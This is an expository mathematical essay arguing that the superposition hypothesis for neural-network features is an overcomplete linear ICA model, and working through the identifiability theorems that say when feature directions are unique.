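# The superposition hypothesis as an overcomplete linear ICA model

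## Features, superposition and independent component analysis

The superposition hypothesis is that a neural network represents more properties of its input, or features, than it has dimensions. Each feature would have its own direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and the network would add together the directions of whichever features are present. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method, dating mainly from the 1990s, for separating such sums into their components when the components are unknown. If the features are statistically independent, the hypothesis and ICA describe the same model. Theorems about when ICA has a unique answer then bear on whether a layer has one correct list of features or many equally good ones.

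### Activation vectors and features

For each input, such as one token of text (a word or a piece of one), a layer of a neural network produces a list of $m$ numbers, the activation vector $h$. If the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of $h$ separately, the coordinates are called neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of this kind in a small language model. The layer has 512 neurons, so $m = 512$ and every token becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space.

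Researchers who want to understand the network need to know what those numbers stand for, and much of the evidence points to directions. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Start with the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned examples of this sort into a general picture. A feature is a property of the input with some value $s_i$, and its direction $a_i$ is the vector that it adds to the activation vector when its value is 1. With $n$ features,

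$$h = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + \dots + s_n a_n = As,$$

where $s$ lists the feature values and $A$ is the $m \times n$ matrix whose columns are the feature directions.

Features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, but the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is linear. Elhage and colleagues expect this linearity because networks consist mostly of linear maps, which makes directions a natural format for representing features. They considered three working definitions of a feature but did not want to commit to any of them.

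### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In the simplest arrangement, each neuron would represent one feature. Some neurons seem to work this way, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the vision model InceptionV1. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties, so a researcher learns little from knowing that one is active. Bricken and colleagues mention an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

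The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are $n > m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and a single neuron then takes part in many features. Overlap causes interference, because measuring feature $i$ by how far $h$ points along $a_i$ also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps $a_i$. Interference can be small for two reasons. A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and features tend to be sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. For example, few texts mention any given person. Features that could interfere are therefore rarely active together.

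The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which two features share a single dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h = s_1 - s_2$. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the negative part as the second is wrong only when both features are active and cancel. With $p = 0.01$, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear decoder accounts for at most half of that variance, however rare the features are, so accurate recovery requires a nonlinear decoder as well as sparsity.

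Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The hypothesis is about feature directions and their number, and the behaviour of individual neurons is weak evidence about either. If two features lie on perpendicular directions and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with one on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron for reasons unrelated to overlapping directions.

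Elhage and colleagues could inspect the directions because they trained small networks on features they had made up. For a real language model, nobody knows $A$ or $s$, and a researcher has to estimate both from a large sample of activation vectors.

### Separating mixed voices

Statisticians met the same predicament in the cocktail-party problem, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) use to open their tutorial *Independent Component Analysis*. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances:

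$$h_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad h_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2.$$

The voices $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sources, and the four weights make up the mixing matrix $A$. Its first column gives the loudness of the first speaker at each microphone, so it corresponds to a feature direction in a network. Anyone who knew the weights could solve the two equations for the voices. Without the weights, the equations alone don't determine the voices, because every invertible matrix yields some pair of candidates.

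ICA solves this problem by assuming that the sources are independent, meaning that at any instant, the value of one voice gives no information about the other. Formally, the joint density is the product of the separate densities, $p(s_1, s_2) = p_1(s_1)\,p_2(s_2)$. Mixtures of the voices do not have this property, because both microphones pick up both speakers. Hyvärinen and Oja consider the assumption realistic in many applications and say it need not hold exactly in practice.

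Whether independence is enough is a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with a coin. Enough flips of a real coin determine its probability of heads. A computer could simulate the coin by drawing a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and printing "heads" whenever the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 produces the same distribution of flips as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Neither more data nor a better algorithm can distinguish the two settings, because the model itself is not identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues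 say that interpreting the fitted parameters of such a model seems futile.

Even in the best case, the recordings don't fully determine the voices. Doubling $s_1$ and halving $a_1$, or reversing the sign of both, doesn't change the product $s_1 a_1$, which is all that reaches the microphones. The order of the speakers is also undetermined, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order. Users of ICA therefore adopt a convention, usually that every source has variance 1, and call the model identifiable if the distribution of the data determines everything except order and scale. For a neural network, ICA could at most recover a set of lines through the origin, one per feature, without names or a natural unit of strength.

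### Why correlations are not enough

Correlation is too weak a test for dependence, because dependent variables can be uncorrelated. Hyvärinen (2013), in the review *Independent component analysis*, gives the example of data that fall with equal probability on the four points $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The two coordinates have zero correlation, but if the first is $-1$, the second must be 0.

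The consequence for ICA is easiest to see in a scatter plot. Suppose two independent sources each take values spread evenly between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$, so that each has variance 1. Many pairs $(s_1, s_2)$ fill a square with sides parallel to the axes. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides run along $a_1$ and $a_2$. Most ICA algorithms begin with whitening, which stretches and squeezes the recordings until they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. This makes the parallelogram a square again, but a tilted one, and the covariances don't depend on the angle of the tilt. If the whitened data $z$ have covariance $I$ (the identity matrix), then $Uz$ has covariance $UIU^\top = I$ for every rotation $U$.

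Counting unknowns gives the same result. The covariance matrix of two recordings has three distinct entries and the mixing matrix has four, so one unknown, the angle, is left undetermined. With $m$ recordings the shortfall is $m(m-1)/2$, which is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in $m$ dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, correlations leave 130,816 angles undetermined.

The tilt is still visible in the plot because a square has sides, and statistics beyond the second order can detect it. Excess kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that is zero for a Gaussian, is $-1.2$ for these data along a side of the square and $-0.6$ along a diagonal, while the variance is 1 in both directions. Turning the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible therefore lines them up with the sources. A quarter-turn leaves the square unchanged, which is the ambiguity of order and sign.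 The method fails for Gaussian sources because their scatter plot is a round cloud, which every angle fits equally well.

The classical theorem requires independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, and an invertible mixing matrix with as many recordings as sources. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, apply the corresponding method to three language models. For each layer, they whiten a million activation vectors and search for the rotation whose coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. Human annotators could interpret directions found this way. But a rotation of $m$ axes gives at most $m$ directions, and superposition means $n > m$. This is the overcomplete case, as with three speakers and two microphones. The mixing matrix then has no inverse, so even a listener who knew it exactly could not simply solve for the voices. Recovering the feature directions is a separate problem, which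 depends on whether the recordings still determine the columns of $A$.

### Sparse autoencoders

For the overcomplete case, interpretability researchers mostly use the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results, together with a constant vector. Training lowers both the squared difference between $h$ and the rebuilt vector and a penalty on the size of the numbers, which drives most of them to zero. The learned directions, called the dictionary, estimate the columns of $A$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer, choosing dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 directions.

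Users of an SAE attach descriptions to these directions, monitor a network for particular features, or change a feature's value to alter the network's behaviour. If a second dictionary rebuilt the activations just as well, with just as few active entries, but divided the activations up differently, a description based on the first would be one choice among several. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and they took no official position. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units), and they doubt that SAEs find such a set.

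A low reconstruction error does not show that a method has found the true features. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them. Even when the dictionary is known, the feature values may be ambiguous, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that rule out this ambiguity.

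ICA offers another approach to the problem. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that a probabilistic version of dictionary learning differs from ICA only in having more components than measurements and in allowing for noise. So if a network's features are independent, a theorem about overcomplete ICA could show that there is a single correct set of directions, regardless of the algorithm used to find them, though it would not show that any particular SAE finds them.

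### The argument for unique directions

The superposition hypothesis itself supplies the linear mixing. Sparsity makes non-Gaussian features plausible, since a quantity that is exactly zero on most inputs looks nothing like a bell curve. Independence is an addition. Nothing in the idea of having more features than dimensions requires it, and "written in French" and "mentions Paris" presumably do not occur independently of each other. Written out, the argument is:

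1. Activation vectors are linear mixtures of features: $h = As$, with more features than dimensions.
2. The features are statistically independent of one another.
3. The features are non-Gaussian.
4. The feature directions are distinct, in the sense that no two of them lie on the same line (as $+1$ and $-1$ do in the one-dimensional example).
5. Therefore the distribution of the activation vectors fixes the feature directions uniquely, up to order and scale.

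## Writing the toy model as an ICA model

Elhage and colleagues stated the superposition hypothesis most exactly in the toy model they trained. Because they chose every part of that model, we can check each part against the ICA model $h = As$.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues imagine a large network with one neuron for every feature, and ask whether a smaller layer can store the large network's activity and read it back. They generate the $n$ feature values at random. Each feature is active with probability $p$:

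$$s_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ \text{uniform on } [0,1] & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

They call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say that an exponential or power law would also be natural. The model then compresses the $n$ values into $m < n$ numbers and tries to rebuild them:

$$h = As, \qquad \hat{s} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top A s + b).$$

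ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of $n$ learned constants. To estimate feature $i$, the model takes the inner product of $h$ with $a_i$, adds $b_i$ and cuts the result off at zero. A slightly negative $b_i$ discards small amounts of interference. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to reduce the average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,(s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets the cost of an error on feature $i$.

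*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents the colours red, green and blue by three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose each colour is an independent toy feature with $p = 0.05$. Then 85.7% of the activation vectors are exactly zero, because no feature is active. Another 13.5% have one active feature and lie on one of three spokes that run out from the origin along $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Only about 0.7% fall between the spokes. A scatter plot would therefore show three feature directions, even though there are only two dimensions.

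### The translation

The table sets the toy model, in its original letters, beside the ICA model.

| Toy model | ICA model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector $x$ | Sources $s$ | Same |
| Weight matrix $W$ with columns $W_i$ | Mixing matrix $A$ with columns $a_i$ | Same |
| Hidden vector $h = Wx$ | Recordings $h = As$, without noise | Same |
| More features than hidden dimensions | More sources than recordings | Same (the overcomplete case) |
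| A separate random draw for each feature | Independent sources | Same, but not among the toy model's stated assumptions |
| Zero with probability $S = 1-p$, otherwise uniform | Non-Gaussian sources | The toy model is more specific |
| Feature values never negative | Sign left open | The toy model adds information |
| Importance $I_i$ | None | Influences $W$ during training |
| Bias $b$, ReLU output and loss | None | Influence $W$ during training |

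Elhage and colleagues state three major assumptions: features are sparse, they outnumber the neurons, and they vary in importance. Sparsity matters in ICA only as a source of non-Gaussianity, and importance doesn't matter at all. Independence, which ICA requires, is not among the three assumptions, but the toy model has it because the features are drawn independently. Elhage and colleagues do mention it when they define "uniform superposition", the special case of independent features with equal sparsity and importance. They also ran some experiments with correlated features and list the effect of dependence among their open questions. Four years later, Ivanitskiy and colleagues state explicitly that the entries of the toy feature vector are independent, but they too name only sparsity and the surplus of features as the model's key assumptions.

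The omission is easy to overlook because independence does some of the work in the original analysis. To explain why superposition occurs, Elhage and colleagues sort inputs by the number of active features and write the loss as

$$L = p^n L_n + \dots + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + (1-p)^n L_0,$$

where $L_k$ collects the loss on inputs with $k$ active features. The weights are products of single-feature probabilities, which is correct only if the features switch on independently. When $p$ is small, the last two terms dominate, and the explanation rests mainly on $L_1$. If two features always occurred together, no input would have just one of them active, and neither would contribute to $L_1$.

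The word "independent" is also used more loosely in this literature. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, describes the superposition hypothesis as the claim that representations are composed of "independent features". Elhage and colleagues speak of "independently understandable" features, whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. "Written in French" and "mentions Paris" are independently understandable, since each means the same thing whether or not the other is present, but they can still be strongly correlated. So a claim that a network has independent features in this sense doesn't establish the second premise of the uniqueness argument.

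### Importance, sign and the decoder

Importance affects the activations only through $A$. Elhage and colleagues found that it affects both the directions and the lengths of the columns during training, but a column's length doesn't reliably indicate its feature's importance. In one experiment with 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances $0.7^i$, the model learned perpendicular columns of length about 1 for the five most important features and columns of length zero for the other fifteen. The first feature is about four times as important as the fifth, but their columns are equally long. The fifteen dropped features contribute nothing to $h$, so for ICA this is a model with $n = 5$. ICA could recover only as many features as the layer represents, which may be far fewer than would be useful.

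The scale ambiguity hides any difference in length between feature directions. A toy feature has variance $p/3 - p^2/4$. Under the usual convention that every source has variance 1, a direction of true length 1 gets the length $\sqrt{p/3 - p^2/4}$, which is 0.127 for $p = 0.05$ and 0.058 for $p = 0.01$. The rarer feature therefore appears to have the shorter direction even if both true lengths are 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions that SAE users often normalise the decoder columns instead. The true lengths could be measured from the ends of the spokes if every feature value were known to peak at 1, as in the toy model, but nobody knows this for a real network.

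The toy model constrains the signs of features more than ICA does. Ordinary ICA leaves the sign open, so Liu and Han, whose components take both signs, had annotators inspect the positive and negative sides where needed. If feature values are never negative, the sign of $s_i$ can't be reversed, and each line through the origin becomes a ray. But this constraint isn't enough to fix the sign when the model also includes an unknown constant vector, as SAEs do. The value $1 - s_i$ is never negative either, and since $s_i a_i = a_i + (1 - s_i)(-a_i)$, the model can replace $s_i$ with $1 - s_i$ and reverse $a_i$ if it adds $a_i$ to the constant. Sparsity is then needed to rule out $1 - s_i$, which equals 1 on most inputs and is almost never zero.

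It is unclear whether real features are non-negative. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports earlier findings that SAEs with non-negative codes often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions. Such a pair may be two features or the two halves of one signed feature. In ICA, both cases would count as one source on one line, which is why the uniqueness argument requires distinct lines. The paper lets codes take either sign and, as in ordinary ICA, treats two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and signs of their directions.

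The generative model does not include the bias, the ReLU or the loss, because after training the distribution of $h$ depends only on $A$ and the distribution of $s$. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two interpretations of the toy model, one of which is the geometry of how features are encoded. The ICA translation covers only this one.

But the decoding half determines which $A$ the encoder ends up with. Without the ReLU, the model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, because interference adds more to the loss than the extra features remove. With the ReLU, an inactive feature whose direction has a negative inner product with the active one adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU sets its negative reading to zero. In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the experiments, reported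 that the conditions for superposition look quite different under other activation functions. Training the toy model is close to placing the microphones in the cocktail-party problem to suit a particular method of reading the voices, which nobody does in that problem. It can favour exactly opposite directions, which violate a premise of the ICA argument. An ICA theorem takes $A$ as given, so knowing how $A$ arose helps only in judging whether the theorem's conditions are likely to hold.

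### Generated and computed features

In the cocktail-party problem, the voices cause the recordings. Similarly, in the toy model, a random-number generator produces $s$ and the layer then mixes it. A real network instead starts from a text or an image $x$ and computes the features from it. Shi and colleagues write such features as $s_i = \rho_i(x)$, where $\rho_i$ is a function such as "is written in French". The network adds no randomness, so any probability distribution of $s$ comes from the random choice of $x$.

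In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that one theory can cover both cases. In their main account, hidden variables such as "there is an elephant" generate an image through a function $g$, and the network turns the image into an activation vector through a function $f$. They concede that this account is somewhat controversial and compare it to positing a Platonic reality. In the alternative, which they consider more widely accepted, $g$ instead extracts features from the image and ignores some of the detail, which the network ignores too. They say their theory works either way, as long as the combined map from features to activations ($f \circ g$ in the first case, $f \circ g^{-1}$ in the second) is invertible.

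Requiring invertibility is too strict under superposition, where $A$ has no inverse. In the colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, dark red, with values $(1/3, 0, 0)$, and a salmon colour, with values $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, both map to $(1/3, 0)$. Excluding inputs with all three colours active would ensure that each point came from only one input, but independent features can all be active together. If each is active with probability 0.05, all three are active on one input in 8,000. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, since the theorem they use to show that the combined map is linear assumes equal numbers of latent variables and dimensions.

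The conclusion also holds under a weaker condition. ICA requires the activation vector to be a linear function of the feature values, $f(x) = A\rho(x)$, but this function need not be invertible. The distribution of $h$ then depends on $A$ and on the joint distribution of $s = \rho(x)$, whether a generator drew $s$ first or the network computed it from a text. Feature values computed from the same text can still be independent. For example, the tens and units digits of a uniformly random whole number from 0 to 99 are independent, although both are functions of the same number.

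Voices can be expected to be independent when the speakers ignore each other, but there is no such physical reason to expect independence between features of the same sentence, and whether they are independent depends on the corpus. Suppose two features are each active on 20% of tokens in computer code and 2% of tokens in prose, and are independent within each kind of text. In an equal mixture, each is active on 11% of tokens. If they were independent in the mixture, both would be active on 1.21% of tokens, but the actual figure is 2.02%, because a token with one of the features probably comes from code. The matrix $A$ belongs to the trained network and stays the same across corpora if the linear model holds, so a researcher would need only one corpus on which all the features vary independently.

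For the recordings, a unique answer would identify the speakers, who existed before the recordings were made. For a network, it would give one set of independent functions of the text whose weighted sum equals the activations, but we would still have to test whether later layers use those functions.

### Compressed sensing, sparse coding and factor analysis

The equation $h = As$ appears in several other fields, which differ in what they take as known and what they assume about $s$.

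Compressed sensing recovers the feature values $s$ from $h$ when $A$ is known. If $s$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries and $A$ is suitable, about $k\log(n/k)$ measurements (entries of $h$) are enough, up to a constant factor. This guarantee can cover every sufficiently sparse $s$, so it requires no assumptions about the distribution of $s$ or the independence of its entries. Elhage and colleagues use the corresponding lower bound to limit superposition in their model. With about $pn$ features active at once, $m$ must be at least on the order of $np\log(1/p)$. Ignoring the constant, that allows about 22 features per dimension at $p = 0.01$ and about 145 at $p = 0.001$. They also point out that compressed-sensing algorithms can solve an optimisation problem for each input, while the toy model has to recover the features with a single layer.

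Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse that single layer, again with $A$ given. For independently active on-or-off features, they prove that the layer identifies the active set with high probability when $A$ has suitable geometry and the expected number of active features is up to order $m/\log n$. These results show that a network could recover its own features, because training can fit the later weights to $A$, whereas an outside observer has to find $A$ first.

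Sparse coding, in the sense Elhage and colleagues use, treats both $A$ and $s$ as unknown. (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reserves the term for a fixed $A$ and calls the harder problem dictionary learning.) Klindt and colleagues describe the standard method, which minimises

$$\sum_t \Big( \lVert h_t - A s_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_{ti}| \Big)$$

over a sample of activation vectors $h_t$. It alternates between estimating the feature values with $A$ fixed and updating $A$ with the values fixed, keeping every column at length 1. The penalty has a probabilistic reading. If the noise is Gaussian and each feature has a density proportional to $e^{-|s_i|/\beta}$, then minimising this expression over $s_t$ finds the most probable feature values. A sum of penalties corresponds to a product of densities, so this prior treats the features as independent. But the method can be useful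 when the prior is false, and ICA's uniqueness theorems lose their footing when independence is false. A hard limit of $k$ active features even contradicts independence, because once $k$ features are active, all the others must be zero.

Factor analysis explains correlated measurements as linear mixtures of a few hidden factors plus noise. In its standard form the factors are Gaussian, which removes the uniqueness that ICA offers. For example, the three colour directions satisfy $AA^\top = \tfrac{3}{2} I$, so independent Gaussian features of variance 1 would produce a round cloud with variance $3/2$ in every direction. Two perpendicular directions of length $\sqrt{3/2}$ would produce the same cloud, so we could not determine even the number of features from the data. The sparse toy features also give equal variance in every direction, but the data still have visible spokes along the feature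 directions. The linear version of the toy model cannot use this extra information because its squared error depends only on means and covariances. This is why Elhage and colleagues could substitute Gaussian features when they analysed it.

### The ICA link in print

Researchers usually relate superposition to compressed sensing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies the features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes superposition as arguably just an application of compressed sensing and frames to neural representations. Frames are overcomplete generalisations of orthogonal bases. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (2025) uses the hypothesis as a data-generating process in which polysemantic features arise from true monosemantic ones, which is already close to the ICA view.

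Liu and Han approach ICA as a practical method. They found that the directions in public SAEs are much more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAEs are not trained for this. They suggest that sparse reconstruction implicitly picks up the signal that ICA is designed to find. They present their method as a smaller complement to an overcomplete dictionary.

Klindt and colleagues seem to come closest to stating the link. They note that ICA calls their latent variables "sources", and they cite Pierre Comon's 1994 work on ICA for the linear problem that remains once the combined map is linear. The journal version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), says that trained classifiers recover latent features "up to linear mixing". When features outnumber dimensions, however, both versions undo the mixing with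 compressed sensing and sparse coding, which rely on sparsity. The use of a theorem about independent sources at that point, the row-by-row translation and the weaker condition for computed features all follow from the definitions of the two models and do not come from these papers.

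## What the identifiability theorems prove

The uniqueness argument compares two models of the same activation vectors. One has directions $A$ and sources $s$, the other has directions $B$ and sources $r$, and $As$ and $Br$ have the same distribution. Throughout, the sources within each model are independent and none of them is constant. Whether $B$ must have the same columns as $A$, apart from order and scale, depends on whether there are more sources than dimensions and on how many of the sources are Gaussian.

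### As many features as dimensions

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if $n = m$ and $A$ is invertible, then $A$ is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that the result extends to $n < m$ if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent.

The main tool is a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose $As$ and $Br$ have the same distribution and $B$ is invertible. Then we can write $r = Cs$ with $C = B^{-1}A$, so each entry of $r$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $s$. The entries of $r$ are independent of each other, so a non-Gaussian $s_j$ can appear in only one of them, and column $j$ of $C$ has a single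 non-zero entry. If all the sources are non-Gaussian, $C$ only reorders and rescales them, so $A = BC$ has the same columns as $B$ up to order and scale.

The argument still holds if one source is Gaussian. Each of the $n-1$ non-Gaussian sources appears in a different entry of $r$, and the remaining entry contains only the Gaussian source. If the Gaussian source also appeared in a second entry, the two entries would be dependent.

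Two Gaussian sources always spoil the result, whatever the values of $n$ and $m$ and however many non-Gaussian sources accompany them. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are Gaussian with variance 1, then

$$s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If two sources are independent Gaussians with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent, so the directions $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$ explain the data as well as $a_1$ and $a_2$ do. Wang and Seigal give a version of this argument for unequal variances.

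This proof doesn't apply under superposition because $B$ has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse and we can't write $r$ as a linear function of $s$.

### More features than dimensions

The theorem that replaces it comes from a 1973 book by Abram Kagan, Yuri Linnik and C. R. Rao. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, restates it as a comparison of two models and gives a self-contained proof. Suppose no two columns of $A$ are collinear (on the same line through the origin), and likewise for $B$. The two matrices can have any number of columns, and not necessarily the same number. Then:

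- If a column of $B$ is not collinear with any column of $A$, its source is Gaussian.
- If a column of $B$ is collinear with a column of $A$, then either both of their sources are Gaussian or neither is.

If neither model has a Gaussian source, every column of $B$ therefore lies on the same line as a column of $A$. Exchanging the two models gives the converse, so the columns match one to one. Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen published the resulting ICA theorem in 2004. Under this theorem, if no source is Gaussian, $A$ is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are collinear.

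The "only if" part holds because two features on the same line, such as those with directions $+1$ and $-1$, can merge into a single source without changing the data.

There is no upper limit on $n$. A thousand features in a two-dimensional layer would have identifiable directions if the features were independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions lay on the same line. The earlier count of unknowns used only covariances, which fell short even for two voices and two microphones. A covariance matrix holds finitely many numbers, while the full distribution of $h$ holds infinitely many, so the earlier count doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't require the directions to be nearly perpendicular or the features to be sparse.

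The theorem excludes other sets of independent, non-Gaussian sources, in any number, but it doesn't exclude descriptions whose parts are dependent, and there are always many of those. For example, the neurons themselves describe any layer perfectly, with $B$ the identity matrix and $r = h$. This description fails as an ICA model only because neurons that share features are dependent. So the theorem makes the feature directions special among independent descriptions, but it gives no reason to prefer an independent description to a dependent one.

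A rival model might also combine the true directions with additional Gaussian sources. The theorem of Kagan, Linnik and Rao allows this because it only requires the extra sources to be Gaussian, but the 2004 theorem rules it out by imposing the same conditions on both models. The issue doesn't arise for features like those in the toy model, because their values lie between 0 and 1. This keeps $h$ bounded, whereas any model with a Gaussian source can produce arbitrarily large activation vectors.

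### The proof

The proof works with the characteristic function of $h$, which is

$$\varphi_h(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,i u^\top h}\big]$$

for a vector $u$ of $m$ numbers. It is another way of writing down the distribution: two random vectors with the same characteristic function have the same distribution. Since $u^\top h = \sum_j s_j\,(u^\top a_j)$ and the sources are independent, the expectation splits into a product with one factor per source. Taking logarithms (near $u = 0$, where the function is close to 1) turns the product into a sum:

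$$\log\varphi_h(u) = \psi_1(u^\top a_1) + \psi_2(u^\top a_2) + \dots + \psi_n(u^\top a_n),$$

where $\psi_j$ is the logarithm of the characteristic function of $s_j$. Each term is a function of a single number, $u^\top a_j$, so it doesn't change when $u$ moves perpendicular to $a_j$.

The second model gives a sum of the same kind, with functions $\chi_l$ and directions $b_l$. Both sums equal $\log\varphi_h(u)$, so their difference is zero for all small $u$.

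Take three features in two dimensions with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose that a rival model replaces the last direction with $(1,2)$. Write $u = (u_1, u_2)$ and combine the terms for the two shared directions into $f_1 = \psi_1 - \chi_1$ and $f_2 = \psi_2 - \chi_2$. Subtracting one model from the other gives

$$f_1(u_1) + f_2(u_2) + \psi_3(u_1 + u_2) - \chi_3(u_1 + 2u_2) = 0.$$

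We remove every term except the last by taking differences, which means moving $u$ by a small step and subtracting the old equation from the new one.

1. The step $(0, \varepsilon_1)$ leaves $u_1$ unchanged, so $f_1$ drops out.
2. The step $(\varepsilon_2, 0)$ leaves $u_2$ unchanged, so $f_2$ drops out.
3. The step $(\varepsilon_3, -\varepsilon_3)$ leaves $u_1 + u_2$ unchanged, so $\psi_3$ drops out.

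None of these steps is perpendicular to $(1,2)$. They change $u_1 + 2u_2$ by $2\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $-\varepsilon_3$, so what remains is a third difference of $\chi_3$, which is zero for all small steps. A continuous function with this property is a polynomial of degree at most two. Only Gaussian distributions have a quadratic log characteristic function, $i\mu t - \tfrac12\sigma^2t^2$, so the source for $(1,2)$ must be Gaussian. The same reasoning, with a step perpendicular to $(1,2)$, shows that the source for $(1,1)$ must be Gaussian too, so the rival can't exist if the features are non-Gaussian.

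The general proof is the same with more steps, one for each direction to be removed. Each additional step raises the possible degree of the polynomial. For two rival dictionaries of 131,072 directions, the largest size that Bricken and colleagues trained, the bound on the degree is 262,142. But Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that if the log characteristic function of a variable is a polynomial near zero, its degree is at most two, so the number of features doesn't matter to the proof. Forré calls this theorem the most important analytic input of the whole theory.

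The proof uses independence only once, to split the expectation into a product. It uses the fact that the directions are distinct to find the steps, because a step perpendicular to one direction but not to another exists exactly when the two directions are not collinear. It never inverts $A$ or compares $n$ with $m$. The proof still works if an unknown constant vector, such as the one in an SAE, is added to $h$, because the vector contributes only a linear term, which any two steps remove.

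### One Gaussian feature

In the square case, the mixing matrix is still identifiable if one source is Gaussian. With more sources than dimensions, one Gaussian source can make it unidentifiable, and Wang and Seigal proved exactly when this happens.

The non-Gaussian directions are safe, by the theorem of Kagan, Linnik and Rao, so only the direction of the Gaussian source is in doubt. Every cumulant of a Gaussian above the second is zero, which means that its direction leaves a trace only in the covariance matrix

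$$\mathrm{Cov}(h) = v_1\,a_1a_1^\top + v_2\,a_2a_2^\top + \dots + v_n\,a_na_n^\top,$$

where $v_j$ is the variance of source $j$. Each $a_ja_j^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, with the products of the entries of $a_j$ as its entries. Suppose we already have the first $n-1$ directions and want to find the last from this equation. The variances are unknown, because any of the non-Gaussian sources may contain some Gaussian noise of its own. So a vector $b$ can take the place of $a_n$ whenever we can make up for the change by adjusting the other variances.

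Wang and Seigal's criterion applies when no two columns of $A$ are collinear. In that case, $A$ is identifiable if and only if no linear combination of the matrices $a_1a_1^\top, \dots, a_na_n^\top$ equals $bb^\top$ for some vector $b$ that is not collinear with any column of $A$. "Identifiable" here means that the data determine $A$ for every possible choice of independent sources with at most one Gaussian among them. The rival models must have the same number of Gaussian sources as the original and no more sources in total.

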